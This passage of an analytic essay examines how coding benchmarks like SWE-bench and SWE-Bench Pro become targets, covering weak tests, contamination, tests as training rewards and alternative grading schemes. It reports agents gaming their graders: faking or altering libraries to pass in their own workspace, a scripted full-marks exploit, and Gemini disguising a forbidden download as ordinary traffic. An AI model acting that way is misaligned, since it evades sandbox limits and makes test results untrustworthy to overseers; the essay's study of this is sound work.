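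Regrading can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to catch known wrong fixes, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also failed the correct fix. Running each new test on the human fix first catches such mistakes, but a careless regrade could easily make inflated scores too low. It is also often unclear what had improved, because Liu and colleagues found a usable label for a single model in only 61 of 134 Verified entries. Tests can't detect copying, because a copied fix works, so checking an old model for copying requires running it again on new tasks. Researchers can do this indefinitely with an open model, but they can rerun a commercial model only until the company withdraws it.

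Researchers can also give every model the same preparation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares models to students, some of whom crammed harder for an exam, and proposes fine-tuning each model on the same practice data before testing it. Unprepared models should then catch up, because those that had already crammed gain little from more practice. Schools couldn't do the same for students, since they can't give every child an identical extra year of preparation. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model, and it measures what a model could do after practice, whereas customers get the model without that practice.

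Another difference is that passing tests is part of an engineer's job. An agent that learns to run tests, read the errors and correct its code is learning what engineers do every day, whereas a child who learns to eliminate wrong answers on a multiple-choice paper gains little of use outside exams. Gorinova and colleagues class tests as the fastest kind of feedback on a change because results arrive within seconds or minutes, while review and production problems take longer to show up. Training for tests does harm when it teaches an agent to ignore everything the tests leave out. An engineer also has to decide what to test, and hidden tests written by someone else don't measure that skill.

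Teachers divide a fixed number of hours, so drill takes time from reasoning. Training on one coding task may either harm or help another. A small change to the invented teacher from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how much this matters. Let d now be a developer's effort on issue resolution, which the benchmark rewards, and r the effort on other coding skills. Suppose that each makes the other easier, because both need an agent that can search files and run programs. The term for competition between the tasks then changes sign:

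developer's payoff = 9d + 9r − ½d² − ½r² + ½dr + bonus × d

At the developer's best choice, the two derivatives are zero:

9 + bonus = d − ½r

9 = r − ½d

This gives d = 18 + (4/3) × bonus and r = 18 + (2/3) × bonus. A bonus of 3 raises issue resolution from 18 to 22 and the unrewarded skills from 18 to 20. With the original sign, the same bonus reduced the unrewarded task from 6 to 4.

Both positive and negative effects seem to occur in practice. Shibaev and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on issue resolution got worse in most other comparisons. Frontier models have improved at many kinds of coding together, though other training may be the reason. Developers also have limited computing power, so they face some of the same competition between tasks that teachers do.

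Benchmark errors also run both ways. Suppose the hidden tests reject 10% of correct fixes and accept 20% of wrong ones. For an agent that solves a share a of the tasks,

score = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.7a

An agent that solves 40% of the tasks scores 48%, while one that solves 85% scores 79.5%. An automatic discount would correct the first score but make the second less accurate. The tests also understate progress, since a real gain of 45 points appears as 31.5. These error rates are invented, but Dan and colleagues found both kinds of error when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

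Finally, a worn-out coding benchmark can be replaced quickly, whereas the European fuel test stayed in use while the gap between laboratory and road results grew for well over a decade. Dan and colleagues' review took 404 hours of engineers' time, about ten weeks of work for one person. But new coding benchmarks also wear out quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired Pro in the paper that introduced the repaired version. Frequent replacement also makes long-term progress harder to follow, because scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable.

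### What makes software worse

An exam board writes new questions and keeps the answers secret until the exam. Each SWE-bench task instead comes from a fix that a project had already published, so its answer was public from the start.

The answers then keep spreading as other projects copy the code and articles about faulty tasks explain what their tests require. Using fresh issues helps with models trained before the fix appeared, but a benchmark can't use an issue until a human has published the fix, and an agent with internet access can then find it. Private code avoids this problem, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks for the kinds of errors that OpenAI and others found in the public ones.

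The agent can also act on its grader, whereas a pupil has no further contact with the marker after handing in a paper. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the tests ran in the same virtual workspace that the agent had just used. Before running the tests, the grading program restored the test files but not the other software in the workspace. Dan and colleagues confirmed with a scripted agent that it was possible to get full marks without editing the project's code.

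Real agents did something similar on a few tasks. With internet access blocked, some couldn't download a library they needed, so they made a fake version or altered the stored copy. Their solutions passed in their own workspace but failed in a clean one without those changes. In one run, Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as ordinary traffic to the model, and the system rejected it.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized an emissions test, but a coding agent can take a shortcut that no person planned or even knows about. Grading only the saved patch in a fresh workspace blocks this route, but a fake library inside the patch can still get through, so Dan and colleagues search patches for fake libraries separately. When Luo and colleagues repaired other tasks, they similarly found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information reachable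 by another route.

Software tests also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many coding tasks and reinforces whatever it did when the tests passed. Developers also fine-tune models on attempts that passed the tests. If the tests accept a wrong fix, either method trains the model on that fix. School tests affect students less directly, by influencing what teachers teach, and a correct answer doesn't automatically change a student's brain.

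Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026 and extended in November, estimates how often this happens. One dataset in the audit holds the attempts, all of which had passed their tests, that were used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the seven fine-tuned models in Shibaev and colleagues' study. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts beside the correct fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer in a case that the issue described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. After a language model reviewed them, 6.9% of the 873 counted as wrong fixes, and other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. The share was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a more recent one from the chipmaker Nvidia. No person checked the verdicts, and the samples were not drawn at random from all the data developers train on.

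These shares are fairly small, but mistakes in tests don't average out as random errors do. If a grader made occasional random errors, a wrong program that passed once would probably fail when graded again, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the model is consistently rewarded for that mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm weak tests do in training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems for the same number of steps. One copy was rewarded for passing the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred. Zhang repeated this with five random starting points and graded both versions on new problems, using similarly large test sets. The version trained on better tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the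 data make a lead of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points. But the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones was about the same at the end of training as near the beginning, and the untrained model had already been writing the same wrong programs. A Goodhart effect would have required that share to grow during training, and it didn't grow in the two other model families Zhang tested either.

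This experiment is the best objection to the worry about training rewards, but it used tiny models, short problems and only 400 training steps. Frontier agents train on much longer tasks, where they can discover tricks that a small model would never find. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately adding consistent errors of this kind to the reward sometimes caused training to collapse. The experiment shows that weak tests needn't do much damage, but it doesn't establish the same for Claude or GPT-6.

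Benchmark tests and training tests are often both drawn from tests that contributors wrote for their own fixes, and they probably miss the same things. If training taught a model to be careless about error messages, a new benchmark with similar tests wouldn't reveal it. Even the gains on private code can't rule this out, because those tasks also use hidden tests. Detecting it requires a different kind of judge, such as the maintainers in METR's study. They didn't become more likely to reject passing changes from newer models, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate decline in quality.

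### A benchmark never published

If an auditor had secretly built a second SWE-bench from private code in 2023 and tested every new model on it, no company could have aimed for a high score on it. If the public and secret benchmarks both rose by 60 points over the next few years, premise 3 would be false for tasks of this kind. If the public one rose by 60 and the secret one by only 40, a third of the public gain would not have carried over.

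That still wouldn't show that competition was to blame, since developers might have trained on the public fixes by accident. A second secret benchmark, made from public code, could separate the two explanations. Models would have seen its fixes too, but developers would have had no reason to prepare for its tasks. If scores there rose 60 points, general exposure to public code would explain the shortfall on private code. A rise of 40 would suggest a cause specific to the famous benchmark, such as deliberate tuning or exposure to articles about its tasks.

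The private and held-out parts of SWE-Bench Pro come close to being both secret benchmarks, but Scale AI publishes scores only for the private part, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Secrecy would also prevent anyone outside from checking the auditor's tests.

Removing the leaderboard wouldn't remove all the pressure to pass tests. Developers would still reward models for passing them during training, because tests are an easy and fairly accurate way to recognize working code. If that made the code worse in ways tests can't detect, both secret scores would keep rising. Passing tests would then be a poorer sign of good code, but critics would be wrong to blame the leaderboard for everything.

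### Tests that accept exactly the correct fixes

Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where a solution passes if and only if it meets the instructions. A benchmark of 500 valid tasks would have no weak tests or wrongful rejections, and regrading would never change a score.

Even with perfect tests, an agent could score 100% by finding or remembering all 500 published fixes, because those fixes are correct. It might then fail to fix a new bug. Passing the tests doesn't establish that the agent would have found the fixes unaided, so premises 3 and 4 could both be true of a benchmark with no grading errors. To prevent this, the benchmark needs unfamiliar tasks as well as good tests. Perfect tests would be much closer to ideal as training rewards, since a model could never earn a reward for a wrong fix.

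Real benchmarks are still some way from this standard. After SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks and found wrong fixes that passed the tests in 23 of them. This measures what the tests allow, which can differ greatly from what agents do when they try to solve the task. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer tasks, the same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Yet Rajan's strict review confirmed only 12 wrong patches, or 0.9%, among 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on its leaderboard. Both figures are lower bounds.

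Some issues also have no exact set of correct fixes. If a user writes only that an error message is confusing, reasonable engineers will disagree about which rewording is acceptable. Someone has to write down what counts as correct before a test can be exact, and doing so is part of the engineer's work.

### A leaderboard scored by maintainers

Suppose instead that maintainers read every change and the score is the share they would merge. This would answer much of the objection to premise 1, because maintainers notice poor structure and needless edits that tests miss.

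Grading this way would also take a lot of reviewers' time. If a review takes 20 minutes, grading one agent on 500 tasks takes about 167 hours, and grading the 133 Verified entries that Martinez and Franch counted would take about 22,000 hours. Approval is also noisy. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of human changes that their own projects had previously merged. Gorinova and colleagues put the acceptance of real pull requests among the signals closest to the truth, but warn that it arrives late and is hard to trace to any one cause.

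More importantly, approval would become the new target. Developers could train agents to write reassuring descriptions or to avoid any change that might start an argument. If they rewarded agents using a model trained to predict maintainers' decisions, they would repeat the setup in which Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall. Some of what agents learned would be useful, since clear explanations and small changes make review easier. But it is hard to tell at the time of merging which changes will need a later fix, so an agent could get better at winning approval without writing more reliable code. To detect this, the organizers would have to follow the accepted changes for months and count how many needed repair.
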